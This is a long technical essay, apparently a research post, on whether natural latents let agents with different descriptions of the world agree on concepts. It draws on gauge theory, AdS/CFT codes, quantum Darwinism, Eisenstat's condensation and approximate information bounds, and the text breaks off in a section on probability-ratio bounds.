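Wallace (2014), in *Deflating the Aharonov-Bohm Effect*, considers two overlapping regions that surround the coil together but not individually. The magnetic field is zero in each region, and a gauge transformation can set the potential to zero throughout either one, so each looks like empty space on its own. But a loop that passes through both regions and encloses the coil has a non-zero phase. Philosophers call such a case non-separable, because a full description of the parts leaves out something about the whole.

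Wallace argues that this conclusion comes from ignoring the electrons' own field ψ. A gauge transformation changes both the phase θ of ψ (in suitable units) and the potential A, but it doesn't change ∇θ − A, which is defined wherever ψ is not zero. Adding this quantity up along both sides of the coil gives the phase of the whole loop, apart from its sign and any complete turns. The two regions together then determine the flux, as in the second row of the table.

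The argument requires ψ to be non-zero where the regions overlap, though ψ can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ there. Wallace points out that in the quantum mechanics of a single particle, ψ can't be exactly zero throughout a region for more than an instant. A field that small would be hopeless to measure in practice, but his claim concerns what the facts about each region determine in principle.

*Holism as the empirical significance of symmetries* (Gomes, 2019) shows that the gauge-invariant facts about two regions can fail to determine how the regions are related, even when space has no holes. If charged matter is present inside each region but vanishes at their shared boundary, these facts leave one angle undetermined, the phase of the matter in one region relative to the other. This angle is physical, since changing the phase in one arm of a beam splitter by a constant amount shifts the interference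 pattern. If the matter doesn't vanish at the boundary, the facts about the regions fix the angle.

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of non-locality is involved. Gomes compares the effect with carrying an arrow around a loop in curved space. For example, suppose we cut a 60-degree wedge from a sheet of paper and join the edges to make a cone. An arrow carried around the tip without being turned comes back rotated by 60 degrees, even though the paper is flat everywhere except at the tip. Gomes considers this kind of non-locality "relatively benign". Aharonov, Cohen and Rohrlich (2015) disagree in *Nonlocality of the Aharonov-Bohm Effect*. They distinguish a continuous aspect of the effect, which local gauge-invariant variables can sometimes explain, from an instantaneous aspect, which they argue such variables can't.

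The flux fails the redundancy condition for natural latents across the arcs whether or not Wallace is right. The condition requires each part to determine the flux alone, and Wallace concludes that the two parts determine it together.

The failure can also occur without holes or coils. *How to Choose a Gauge?*, a 2021 paper on electromagnetism, explains that in a vacuum region without holes, the parts together determine the whole. A loop that crosses from one part to another is equivalent to two smaller loops, one on each side, whose contributions cancel along the shared border because they run in opposite directions there. But if the smaller loops have independent flux bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the large loop's flux bit is their XOR, and each part alone again leaves 1 bit of it unknown.

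### Gauge/gravity duality

The best-known duality in quantum gravity, the AdS/CFT correspondence, involves a larger mismatch of this kind. It relates a theory of gravity in anti-de Sitter space (the bulk) to a quantum field theory without gravity on the boundary. The boundary has fewer dimensions than the bulk, so a boundary location can't simply match a bulk location.

In 2014, Ahmed Almheiri, Xi Dong and Daniel Harlow compared the correspondence to a quantum error-correcting code, which protects information by spreading it over many parts. If we divide the boundary into three equal regions, any two together are enough to reconstruct a quantity at the centre of the bulk, but a single region contains no information about it. Quantities closer to the boundary can be reconstructed from smaller regions.

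A classical code shows what this does to natural latents. Let b be a quantity at the centre of the bulk, equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Let r be a random number with the same odds, independent of b. The three boundary regions contain

r,  r + b,  r + 2b,

where we keep only the remainder after division by 3. Each number alone is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever b is, so it leaves all log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of b unknown. Any two of the numbers determine b. If the first two are 2 and 0, for instance, then b must be 1.

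Suppose Alice works in the bulk and has two detectors near the centre that both record b, so her natural latent is b. Bob works on the boundary and puts the first two regions into X₁ and the third into X₂. The numbers in the first two regions determine the third, so his natural latent is the third, r + 2b.

Alice's and Bob's latents both have three equally likely values, but they are independent of each other, like the card colours in London and Tokyo. Bob can't get b by choosing a different pair of regions for X₁ either, because the remaining region never reveals b. He could get b if the bulk detectors also sent out light that left a record in every boundary region, but the code alone doesn't create these records.

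According to Cotler and colleagues, the usual division of the bulk into local parts exists only for states whose geometry is close to that of empty anti-de Sitter space. If a black hole forms, some bulk locations are no longer available, and simple models replace them with new locations at the black hole's edge. Alice's X₁ and X₂ may therefore not exist in every state that Bob can describe.

### Does physics select a division?

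If the laws of physics determined a unique division of the world into parts, Alice and Bob could both use it. Cotler and colleagues ask how much of the division we can recover from a quantum system's energy spectrum, the list of energies it can have. The spectrum contains no explicit information about parts, so someone who has only this list can't immediately tell whether the system is a chain of spins or a collection of particles in three dimensions.

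They look for divisions in which the interactions are local, so each involves only a few parts. A random spectrum almost never allows such a division. For example, ten two-level systems have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 energies, but 436 numbers are enough to specify their interactions if each involves at most two systems. Most lists of 1,024 energies therefore don't match any such set of interactions.

But if a local division exists, it is usually the only one. Cotler and colleagues prove this using the fact that a polynomial is either zero everywhere or non-zero almost everywhere. To rule out a second local description close to the first, they construct a polynomial that is zero only for systems with such a description. One system without such a description is then enough to show that almost all systems of the same type have none. They use similar reasoning for descriptions that are further apart.

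They used a computer to find the examples that the proof needs. They generated 1,000 random chains of two-level systems and searched for chains with the same energies as each one. Every search led back to the original chain or to a trivial variation, such as its mirror image. A search on the Ising chain found the known dual, and they discovered many others. They conclude that dualities are exceptions among local systems.

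That result gives limited help to Alice and Bob because their system is one of the exceptions. It has two local descriptions, and the spectrum doesn't determine which to prefer. Cotler and colleagues also prove nothing about systems with infinitely many parts, and they say that AdS/CFT probably doesn't fit their definition of a duality.

Gauge theories fall outside the result for a different reason. The gauge-invariant states of a lattice gauge theory don't divide into independent parts in the ordinary way, and some quantities of a combined region can't be built from the gauge-invariant quantities of its parts. Cotler and colleagues suggest assigning a set of observables to each region instead, but leave open whether that assignment is unique.

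Even a unique set of parts wouldn't determine X₁ and X₂, because Alice and Bob would still have to choose which parts to group together, as with the four cards, and which quantity to measure on each part.

Cotler and colleagues give another reason to prefer local divisions: observers may need them. If an observer consisted of a few parts in a division where every part interacted strongly with all the others, the information that made up the observer would quickly spread through the whole system. Even local interactions could have this effect if they were strong and chaotic. They speculate that the boundary theory in AdS/CFT may be too chaotic for localised observers. If so, any observer will find the bulk division more natural. This would explain why observers use that division, but wouldn't show that the boundary description is wrong.

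### Redundant records in the environment

Quantum Darwinism, a research programme begun by Wojciech Zurek, offers a different route to a shared division. It holds that many observers can agree about an object because its surroundings contain copies of the same information about it. People usually locate a chair by intercepting a small fraction of the light it scatters. Others can intercept other fractions and reach the same conclusion without disturbing the chair.

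Suppose an object is in one of two places with equal odds, and each photon that scatters from it indicates the right place with probability 3/4, independently of the others. One photon leaves 0.81 bits of the location unknown, but a batch of 100 leaves less than a millionth of a bit. If X₁ and X₂ are separate batches of 100 photons, the location is an approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly between the batches, because the photons are independent once the location is known.

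However, whether the records count as copies depends on how we divide the observables. Suppose each photon's record is perfect, so all the records are the same. We could keep the first record and replace each of the others with a note of whether it matches the one before it. We could still reconstruct every original record, but every note would be "match", so only the first record would contain information about the location. If we divide the new list into two batches, the natural latent is a constant.

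Cotler and colleagues point out that researchers studying redundant records generally assume a division into parts from the start. They suggest that the energy spectrum could supply this division. For most local systems, this would explain in two steps why observers agree: the spectrum determines the parts, and interactions then copy some information into many of them. For systems with duals, the spectrum allows more than one division, and information that has many copies in one description may have only one copy in another.

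### Agreement on some division

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires only that the agents can agree on *some* way to divide the data. They don't claim that there is a unique natural division. They usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't require either. Agents who want to communicate can look for parts of the world that have a natural latent and use a word for that latent.

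This resolves part of the difficulty. If the arcs give Alice and Bob nothing to share, they can use two interferometers, or run one on Monday and again on Tuesday while the current stays constant. Wentworth and Lorell describe a general version of the second option. If one component of a system's state almost never changes while the rest is thoroughly scrambled, that component is an approximate natural latent between the system's state now and its state much later.

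But the freedom to choose a division also makes natural latents easy to produce. Suppose two clerks each write down whether a coin toss in Paris matched a coin toss in Rome. Whether the tosses matched is a natural latent over their notebooks, although nobody would consider it an important feature of the world. Any quantity that two devices can record without error is a natural latent for some division, so the existence of such a division is little evidence that the quantity is a useful concept.

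Trying different divisions of the data separates quantities that no data could reveal from quantities that the data contain but don't repeat. The orbit inequality holds however we group the data, so a gauge-variant quantity fails the redundancy condition under every division, apart from the exceptions given earlier. Similarly, no grouping of string data can reveal whether a circle has radius 2 or 1/2. The flux, however, fails under some divisions and passes under others.

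A sceptic may still object that the choice of data depends on the observer. Every measurement is a physical interaction at some scale, and people design instruments around their senses, their theories and what they find worth recording. On this view, even the example of a gas is less objective than it looks. Boltzmann's definition of entropy counts the microscopic states that look the same at a chosen level of detail, so the entropy depends on that level. If we track every detail of an isolated classical gas, a related measure, the Gibbs entropy, never increases.

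The objection is right about where the division comes from, and this is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that two agents already have the same division. But the objection doesn't show that every natural latent changes with the observer. For example, an observer can find the temperature of a gas without choosing a level of detail in advance. Temperature is what distant chunks of the gas have in common, and chunks of many different sizes and positions give the same answer.

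Temperature can remain the approximate natural latent even after a regrouping that spreads every part over the whole object. Suppose the forces between atoms in a crystal act like ideal springs, and the temperature is high enough for classical physics to apply. Alice divides the crystal into chunks, while Bob divides it into its modes of vibration, each of which involves atoms throughout the crystal. At equilibrium, the modes are independent once the temperature is known, and the energy of each roughly indicates the temperature. The energies of a million modes determine it to within about 0.1 per cent. If Bob puts a million modes into X₁ and another million into X₂, his approximate natural latent is the temperature, and so is Alice's.

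The theorem doesn't guarantee this agreement, because Alice and Bob use different divisions. They have to check each case, and in the boundary code the two latents turn out to be unrelated. A boundary observer could adopt the bulk observer's division by working out which combinations of boundary measurements correspond to each bulk detector. The two observers' natural latents would then have to match, though the calculation might be too long to carry out.

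## Does agreement on single latents amount to agreement on a whole theory?

Even when Alice and Bob divide the data the same way, the uniqueness theorem matches only one latent at a time, while a duality matches whole theories. The physical examples below and the counts of possible translations are deductions from the definitions and published theorems.

### What a relabelling loses

Suppose Alice records a temperature in whole degrees from 0 to 99. Bob records the same temperature as a code from 0 to 99, using a list that gives each temperature a different code at random. On his list, 20 degrees has the code 57 and 80 degrees has the code 58. The two latents are isomorphic because the list converts either one into the other, but the neighbouring codes 57 and 58 stand for temperatures 60 degrees apart.

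There are about 10¹⁵⁸ such lists, and the theorem allows all of them. Only one keeps the temperatures in order, and only that list and its reverse preserve the distances between them. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this in their gas example, where they expect the natural latent to be "approximately (isomorphic to) temperature".

The loss makes laws harder to state. If Alice mixes equal amounts of water at 20 and 80 degrees, she can average the temperatures to predict the result, 50 degrees. The average of Bob's codes is 57.5, which doesn't stand for anything, so he needs a table with 5,050 entries, one for each pair of codes. Small errors can also become large ones for Bob. A thermometer that reads one degree too high makes Alice's value wrong by one degree, but it could change Bob's code from 57 to 3.

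Bob can undo the scrambling of the codes if the observables have their own scale. For each code, he can calculate the average energy of a chunk of gas, then sort the codes by that average. The theorem doesn't provide this scale, since it would still hold if someone had scrambled the observables too.

If a natural latent is exact, he also can't judge how close two codes are by how much their predictions overlap. Each observable determines the latent's value, so two different values never lead to the same observation, and all pairs of values are equally far apart by this measure. In a real gas, by contrast, neighbouring temperatures lead to overlapping predictions.

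Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem when two teams train models on the same data and get different latents. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) proves that distances, angles and volumes can still be identified reliably if we measure them in a way that respects the model's geometry. For example, suppose Alice records a temperature T in kelvins and Bob records T². The steps from 300 to 310 K and from 310 to 320 K are equal on Alice's scale, but they are 6,100 and 6,300 on Bob's. If both measure a step by how much it changes the predicted energy of an ideal gas, they agree that the steps are equal.

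### Relations among several latents

Relabelling can change the form of a law without destroying the relation it describes. Suppose Alice and Bob share readings from two thermometers, two pressure gauges and two density meters, all exact and attached to the same gas. Temperature, pressure and density are then natural latents, each over its own pair of instruments. Alice finds that pressure is a constant times density times temperature. If Bob's latents are the logarithms of Alice's, he finds that his pressure is a constant plus his density plus his temperature. If his latents are scrambled codes for hers, he has only a table, but it contains the same relation.

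In general, suppose Alice's latents satisfy Λ₃ = F(Λ₁, Λ₂), and let gᵢ be the function that translates her Λᵢ into Bob's Λᵢ′. Then

Λ₃′ = g₃(F(g₁⁻¹(Λ₁′), g₂⁻¹(Λ₂′))).

Relations among Alice's latents carry over to Bob's because exact natural latents are functions of the shared data, so a relation among them is a fact about that data. Statistical relations carry over for the same reason, but only if Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of all six instruments. If they agree only about each pair of instruments separately, Alice might think that high temperatures go with high pressures while Bob thinks the two are unrelated, even though each of her latents would still be isomorphic to his.

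Two people can also agree on a latent but disagree about how it changes. Suppose two dials both show the state of a machine, which is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Alice thinks the state goes up by one each day and returns to 0 after 3. Bob thinks it alternates daily between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, depending on where it starts. They make the same predictions about the dials on any single day, and the state is a natural latent for both of them. But the machine returns to its starting state after four days in Alice's theory and after two in Bob's, and no relabelling of the states can remove that difference. If they also agreed on the joint distribution of Monday's and Tuesday's readings, they would have to agree on which state follows which.

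Even then, the theorem gives a separate translation for each day's latent, while a duality uses the same translation for every day. If a machine's state never changes but Bob raises all his labels by one each day, Alice's description stays constant while Bob's rises, so no single translation works for every day.

A duality must also match quantities that are not part of any natural latent, such as the velocity of a single molecule. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) acknowledges that natural latents might show which variables belong in a high-level law, such as a gas law, but reveal little about the law itself or how best to represent the variables. He adds that knowing the natural latent isn't enough to generate a realistic sample of the fine detail in a small region.

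In quantum theories, a duality must also preserve an algebra in which the order of multiplication matters. For example, position times momentum differs from momentum times position by iħ, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. No measurement gives exact values for both, so no set of records contains both as observables.

The algebra still constrains the recorded results. Suppose a physicist prepares many electrons in the same way and measures the spin of each along one of three perpendicular axes, recording each result as +1 or −1. The squares of the three expected averages add up to at most 1. In two large batches of results, these averages are approximate natural latents, and any translation preserves the limit. But a duality has to preserve the algebra's multiplication rule itself, and the limit is only a consequence of that rule.

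### Splitting a latent into parts

A theory usually has many variables, while a natural latent combines everything that the observables share into one. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each reveal the same two fair bits, a and b. The natural latent is the pair. Alice might describe it as a and b, and Bob as a and "whether a and b differ". The uniqueness theorem implies that their pairs carry the same information, but not that each of Alice's variables matches one of Bob's.

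Writing on LessWrong, Daniel C calls the choice of how to decompose a world model "an additional degree of freedom" and suggests that agents keep separate concepts so they can use only the information they need on each occasion. Wentworth notes that the natural latent conditions can sometimes pick out the parts. In an electronic circuit, for example, one component of the overall summary may be natural over the chunks of one wire, and another over the chunks of a transistor.

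Eisenstat's theory of condensation makes this idea systematic. It gives each latent a scope, the set of observables it helps to explain. Three observables have seven possible scopes. The latents whose scopes include a given observable must together determine it.

A score then measures how economically the latents are organised. For any set Q of observables, we look up every latent whose scope overlaps Q and add up

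H(latent | all latents with larger scopes that contain its own).

The total can't be less than the entropy of the observables in Q. If it equals that entropy for every choice of Q, the condensation is perfect.

*Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal odds. The topic accounts for 1 bit, and each word adds 1 bit of its own. The following table compares three choices for which words the topic's scope includes. Any word outside that scope needs a latent that stores the whole word.

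| Words in Q | Entropy of the words | No separate topic | Topic with scope {2, 3} | Topic with scope {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 bits | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 bits | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Only the last column is perfect. The others sometimes count the topic more than once.

Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when every observable in a latent's scope determines that latent, and latents depend on one another only through latents with larger scopes. These two conditions resemble redundancy and mediation.

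### Agreement on a latent and those above it

Eisenstat's agreement theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same observables, Alice's and Bob's. For any scope, Alice's latents at that scope and at all scopes containing it are together a function of Bob's latents at the same scopes, and vice versa. *Elementary Condensation* calls this agreement "cumulative" because Alice and Bob may distribute the information differently among their latents.

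For a scope of two observables, this follows from the uniqueness theorem. The latents at and above {X₁, X₂} are the ones that help explain both observables. In a perfect condensation, each observable determines these latents, and the two observables are independent given them. The latents together are therefore a natural latent over X₁ and X₂, so Alice's collection must be isomorphic to Bob's.

The individual latents can differ completely. Let T and S be independent fair bits. X₁ and X₂ each record both bits, and X₃ records only T. Alice gives T the scope {X₁, X₂, X₃} and S the scope {X₁, X₂}. Bob uses T too, but replaces S with S XOR T:

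| T | S | S XOR T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both condensations are perfect. X₁ and X₂ each determine Bob's bit just as they determine S, and his bit adds 1 bit of entropy to T, as S does. The pair (T, S) is isomorphic to the pair (T, S XOR T). But Bob's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of S, so S and Bob's bit share no information, even though they occupy the same place in two equally good models.

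The earlier card example, in which Bob shifts the digit on blue cards by one, has the same structure. If Bob's latent also has ten values, he can choose a separate relabelling of the digits for each colour. Even if we count versions as the same when they differ only by a relabelling applied to both colours, there are 10! = 3,628,800 versions of "the digit".

T-duality provides a physical example. It changes the string coupling g, which sets how strongly strings interact, as well as the radius. In units where α′ = 1, the dual radius is 1/R and the dual coupling is g/R. Suppose two sets of collision data reveal both the radius and the coupling, and a list of masses reveals only the radius. Alice considers four combinations equally likely:

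| Alice's radius | Alice's coupling | Bob's radius | Bob's coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.05 |

If Bob's coupling is 0.05, Alice's could be 0.1 or 0.2. On average, his coupling leaves half a bit of hers unknown, but his coupling and radius together determine hers. So even in a standard duality, a single quantity in one description may have no single counterpart in the other.

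The choice of latents can also vary within a single scope. *Elementary Condensation* applied the score to features extracted from GPT-2 small, an early language model. In one test, the first word of each input came from a list of 50 and was repeated as the sixth word. A sparse autoencoder produced features such as "word 1 is *gym*", each active for about 2 per cent of inputs. Principal component analysis split the list more coarsely, with each feature active for about 20 per cent.

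Specifying the word takes 5.64 bits. Four features like "word 1 is *gym*" provide only about 0.56 bits, while four of the coarse splits could provide up to 2.9. As expected, the coarse splits scored better. Both sets describe parts of one variable with one scope, and condensation treats such a variable as a single latent. Eisenstat's theorem predicts that two models with good scores agree on their latents, but the post did not test this.

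### Is the leftover freedom a gauge freedom?

Bob's choice of S XOR T resembles a choice of gauge. He flips S or leaves it alone depending on T, just as a gauge transformation can shift a potential by different amounts at different points. The data don't favour either version, and Alice and Bob would be misled if they compared "the second bit" by name. Alice needs T to translate Bob's bit into hers.

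But S and S XOR T are both observable, since X₁ determines both exactly, whereas no amount of data could reveal the sign s₁ in the earlier two-sign example. Gauge-related configurations also represent the same physical situation, while S = 0 and S = 1 are different situations that lead to different data. Alice and Bob are choosing between two real quantities, like two navigators who record a ship's position differently, one as its distance from port and the other as its distance from a second ship.

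The score reflects this difference. If Alice uses the full pair of signs (s₁, s₂) as a latent for both observables, she uses 2 bits to encode data that contain 1 bit, so her condensation isn't perfect. Replacing S with S XOR T adds no bits.

A stricter score can sometimes decide between the two models. Eisenstat's simple score adds up the full entropy of each latent, without subtracting information already in a larger scope. If S is 1 with probability 0.9, its entropy is 0.47 bits, while the entropy of S XOR T is still 1 bit because T is fair. Alice's model then has the better simple score, 1.47 bits compared with 2. If S is fair, the two models tie.

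### From condensations to natural latents and back

Researchers worked out the relation between natural latents and condensation in 2026. We can turn any natural latent into a condensation by assigning it to all the observables, giving each observable a latent that copies it, and leaving the other scopes empty. Conversely, we can take any group of observables in a good condensation and collect every latent that helps to explain more than one of them. This collection mediates between the observables in the group, but it may satisfy only a weaker redundancy condition, under which we can still recover it after dropping any one of those observables.

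In the example with T and S, the collection for all three observables is the pair (T, S). Any two observables determine it, but X₃ alone does not. Like the three envelopes, these observables have a perfect condensation but no natural latent. The collection is a full natural latent when latents that cover the whole group contain nearly all the information the group shares.

Some data have no perfect condensation either. In the earlier error-correcting code, the numbers in any two of the three boundary regions are independent, so no informative latent in a perfect condensation could have more than one region in its scope. The condensation would have to store the three numbers separately, which would take 4.75 bits, but their joint entropy is only 3.17 bits. The flux example has the same problem if we add a third device that records the XOR of the two arcs. Eisenstat's exact theorem therefore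 doesn't apply to either example.

Condensation also depends on the division into observables, because a scope is a set of observables. An observer in the bulk and one on the boundary would still have to agree on what counts as a single observable before they could compare scopes.

### Does a richer theory leave less freedom?

If Alice and Bob treat T and S as one latent with four values, there are 4! = 24 ways to relabel it. Once they organise the information by scope, their translation has to match T with T. That leaves eight relabellings, because they can choose whether to swap the values of T and, separately for each value of T, whether to swap the values of S. Four of the eight relabel T and S individually. The other four replace S with S XOR T or its opposite.

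A richer theory allows fewer translations, so it leaves less room for two descriptions to differ only in notation. But it also reveals a redundancy that can't be seen in a single latent. If the theory has only one four-valued latent, replacing S with S XOR T only relabels its values. If S and T are separate variables, the same change leaves one of Alice and Bob with S and the other with S XOR T, which share no information even though the two theories are equivalent as wholes.

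Laws can remove some of this freedom. Suppose T flips every day and S never changes. S XOR T then flips every day, so Alice has a conserved bit where Bob has a changing one. If they both write the law as "the first bit flips and the second stays the same", only the four relabellings that relabel T and S separately will fit. But if T stays the same and S flips every day, S XOR T flips too. All eight relabellings then preserve the form of the law, so the law gives Alice and Bob no reason to prefer S to S XOR T.

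## How much of the match survives approximation?

Most of the translations so far have been exact, but real data rarely contain an exact natural latent, and some dualities hold only in a limit, such as at low energies. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem still holds when the natural latent conditions have small errors, but it can fail when the two agents' predictions differ slightly, which limits what it can establish about approximate dualities. The bound on probability ratios, the second version of the communication-line example and the applications to physics below are deductions from the definitions and known results.

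### The approximate theorem

The errors in both conditions can be measured in bits. The mediation error, I(X₁;X₂|Λ), is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given the latent. The redundancy errors, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), are the uncertainty about the latent that remains after observing X₁ or X₂ alone.

Let M be a latent with mediation error m, and let R be a variable with redundancy errors of at most r. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

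H(R|M) ≤ m + 2r.

With two observables, the proof takes only a few steps:

1. Someone who knows M can resolve the remaining uncertainty about R by first looking at X₁. So H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|X₁,M), and the last term is at most H(R|X₁).
2. R alone can't reveal more about X₁ than R and X₂ do together. So I(R;X₁|M) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|M) + I(R;X₁|X₂,M).
3. On the right-hand side, I(X₂;X₁|M) is the mediation error, and I(R;X₁|X₂,M) is at most H(R|X₂).

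Adding these up gives H(R|M) ≤ m + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂). If Alice and Bob both have approximate natural latents, the bound applies in both directions, so each latent nearly determines the other.

The chain of spins shows that this bound can be tight. At K = 3, Alice's latent s₀ has redundancy errors of 0 and 0.16 bits. Bob could instead use s₁₀, which also mediates exactly. Knowing s₁₀ leaves 0.16 bits of uncertainty about s₀, the maximum the bound allows.

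A small leftover entropy also means that Bob can usually guess Alice's latent. If the latent has finitely many values, the chance that his best guess is wrong is at most half the leftover entropy in bits. With 0.12 bits left over, he is wrong at most 6 per cent of the time. But a guess that is usually right doesn't guarantee a small leftover entropy. It could be right 99 per cent of the time and still leave 10,000 bits on average, if the other 1 per cent of cases involve a million unknown bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low entropy may not match other meanings of "approximately determined".

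The orbit inequality also has an approximate version. Given any one observable, at least H(Λ|O) bits of a latent Λ remain unknown, where O is the gauge orbit. If the redundancy error is at most r, then H(Λ|O) is at most r, so an approximate natural latent contains at most r bits of gauge-variant information by the agent's own probabilities. With r = 0.06, the latent could contain at most 0.06 of the 99 gauge bits in the 100-cell lattice.

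### Two batches of coin flips

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The two batches, X₁ and X₂, are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and m = 0. The first batch determines its own median, while the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, so r = 0.058. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the first batch's median to within about 0.12 bits.

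Keeping the two redundancy errors separate, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, improves the bound to 0.058 bits because one of the errors is zero. Direct calculation gives an uncertainty of about 0.041 bits, so even the looser bound is only about three times too large. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. For other coins, both batches almost always have the same median. Across all coins, the medians differ in about 1.8 per cent of cases.

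The median is nearly redundant, but it isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate. The batches share nearly 4 bits of information about the bias, and the median accounts for less than 1 of them.

Conversely, the bias mediates exactly, but two batches always give more information about it than one. A second batch doubles the data and so halves the variance of Carol's estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2 = ½ bit of information however long the batches are. The error for the median, by contrast, halves if Carol makes each batch four times as long.

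### How noise destroys exact latents

Most measurements contain noise, and even occasional errors in copying a shared bit rule out an exact natural latent, though they destroy little of the shared information. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1 per cent of the time, the observables still share 0.955 bits, and at 10 per cent they share 0.714 bits. In both cases the largest exactly redundant variable is a constant.

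Suppose the readings of two instruments follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Unless the readings are perfectly correlated, no informative feature of one always equals a feature of the other. Any latent therefore either explains too little or can't be determined from a single reading.

This trade-off has an exact formula if we use the stochastic redundancy errors, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂). These are never larger than the deterministic errors, so no deterministic latent can beat the formula. For any distribution, the chain rule for information gives

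I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The redundancy errors add up to the information the latent carries about the data, minus the information the observables share, plus the mediation error. A latent that explains all the dependence between the observables usually carries more information than they share, and the excess is the total redundancy error.

For Gaussian readings with correlation ρ, let γ be the correlation that remains given the latent. The mediation error is then ½ log₂ (1/(1 − γ²)), and with that much mediation error, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least

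½ log₂ ((1 + ρ)/(1 + γ)).

A latent built from a single hidden Gaussian quantity achieves this minimum. The following table gives values for ρ = 0.9, where the readings share 1.20 bits.

| Correlation left unexplained | Mediation error | Smallest redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 0.26 | 0.05 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 0.47 | 0.18 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.20 bits | 0 bits |

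The redundancy error falls fastest when the first small part of the dependence is left unexplained. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained, about 4 per cent of the information the readings share, reduces the error by more than a third.

As the instruments improve and the correlation approaches 1, the redundancy error of a latent that mediates exactly rises toward half a bit, and the best balance between the two kinds of error rises toward 0.21 bits. Both drop to zero only when the readings are identical. But the information that the readings share grows without limit, so the errors become a smaller and smaller fraction of it.

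For ρ = 0.9, the smallest possible value of m + 2r is 0.55 bits, nearly half of the information the readings share. For ρ = 0.9999, it is 0.62 bits, about a tenth of the 6.1 bits they share. The theorem therefore guarantees a close match between Alice's and Bob's latents only if their instruments are good enough for the readings to share many bits.

### When predictions only nearly agree

All of these bounds assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values. If their probabilities differ, the usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

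D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

This is the average evidence for P over Q from one observation when P is correct, where 1 bit of evidence doubles the odds. If a coin is fair and Bob thinks it lands heads nine times in ten, each flip provides an average of 0.74 bits of evidence against his belief.

Two agents can have a small KL divergence between them and still have dissimilar natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives the example of a communication line that carries a million random bits. X₁ is the message sent and X₂ is the message that arrives. The two are identical if the line works and unrelated if it is broken.

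Alice is almost certain that the line works, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken. Each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Their predictions are about 50 bits apart in either direction, because either of them would need 50 bits of evidence to reach even odds.

Alice's natural latent is the message. It mediates exactly, X₁ determines it, and X₂ leaves about 10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits of it unknown, or roughly a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is a constant, because he expects the two messages to be unrelated. Its only error is a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are almost perfectly natural, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

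In general, if the message has n bits and each agent gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, their predictions are about k bits apart, while their latents differ by n bits. The errors are about n × 2⁻ᵏ bits, so n can grow exponentially with k while the errors still shrink towards zero.

#### A smaller disagreement

Fifty bits is a large disagreement, since each agent is almost certain that the other is wrong. But the same problem can occur when the agents agree much more closely. Suppose both think the line is probably broken. Alice gives it a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of working, and Bob gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance. The KL divergence is then less than 0.004 bits in either direction.

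A constant is still an excellent natural latent for Alice. For Bob, it leaves about 100 bits of dependence unexplained on average, because one time in 10,000 the observables share a million bits. A better latent for him is the message if X₁ and X₂ match, and "no match" otherwise. Either observable determines this latent to within 0.0015 bits, because Bob is nearly certain in advance that its value is "no match". Its entropy is about 100 bits, and Alice's constant carries no information about it.

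Two agents can therefore make nearly equal predictions without their natural latents matching. The divergence is small because the event they disagree on is rare, but that event carries enough information to change which latent is natural.

Some commenters on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that this is a flaw. A short report of one decisive experiment can lead scientists to adopt a completely different theory, so a little evidence should sometimes change the best abstractions. One commenter suggested that realistic agents would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis and assign probabilities to the hypotheses.

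That suggestion works for the communication line. The latent "the message if they match, otherwise no match" is natural for both agents in the original example, with errors below 10⁻¹³ bits. If they both adopt it, they share a latent and disagree only about how likely each value is. But the natural latent conditions don't require Bob to adopt it, since his constant is also very nearly natural.

#### A bound on probability ratios

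A stricter kind of closeness does preserve the translation. Suppose Bob never gives an outcome more than c times the probability that Alice gives it. If he adds Alice's latent to his model using her probabilities for the latent given the data, its redundancy errors in his model are at most c times those in hers.

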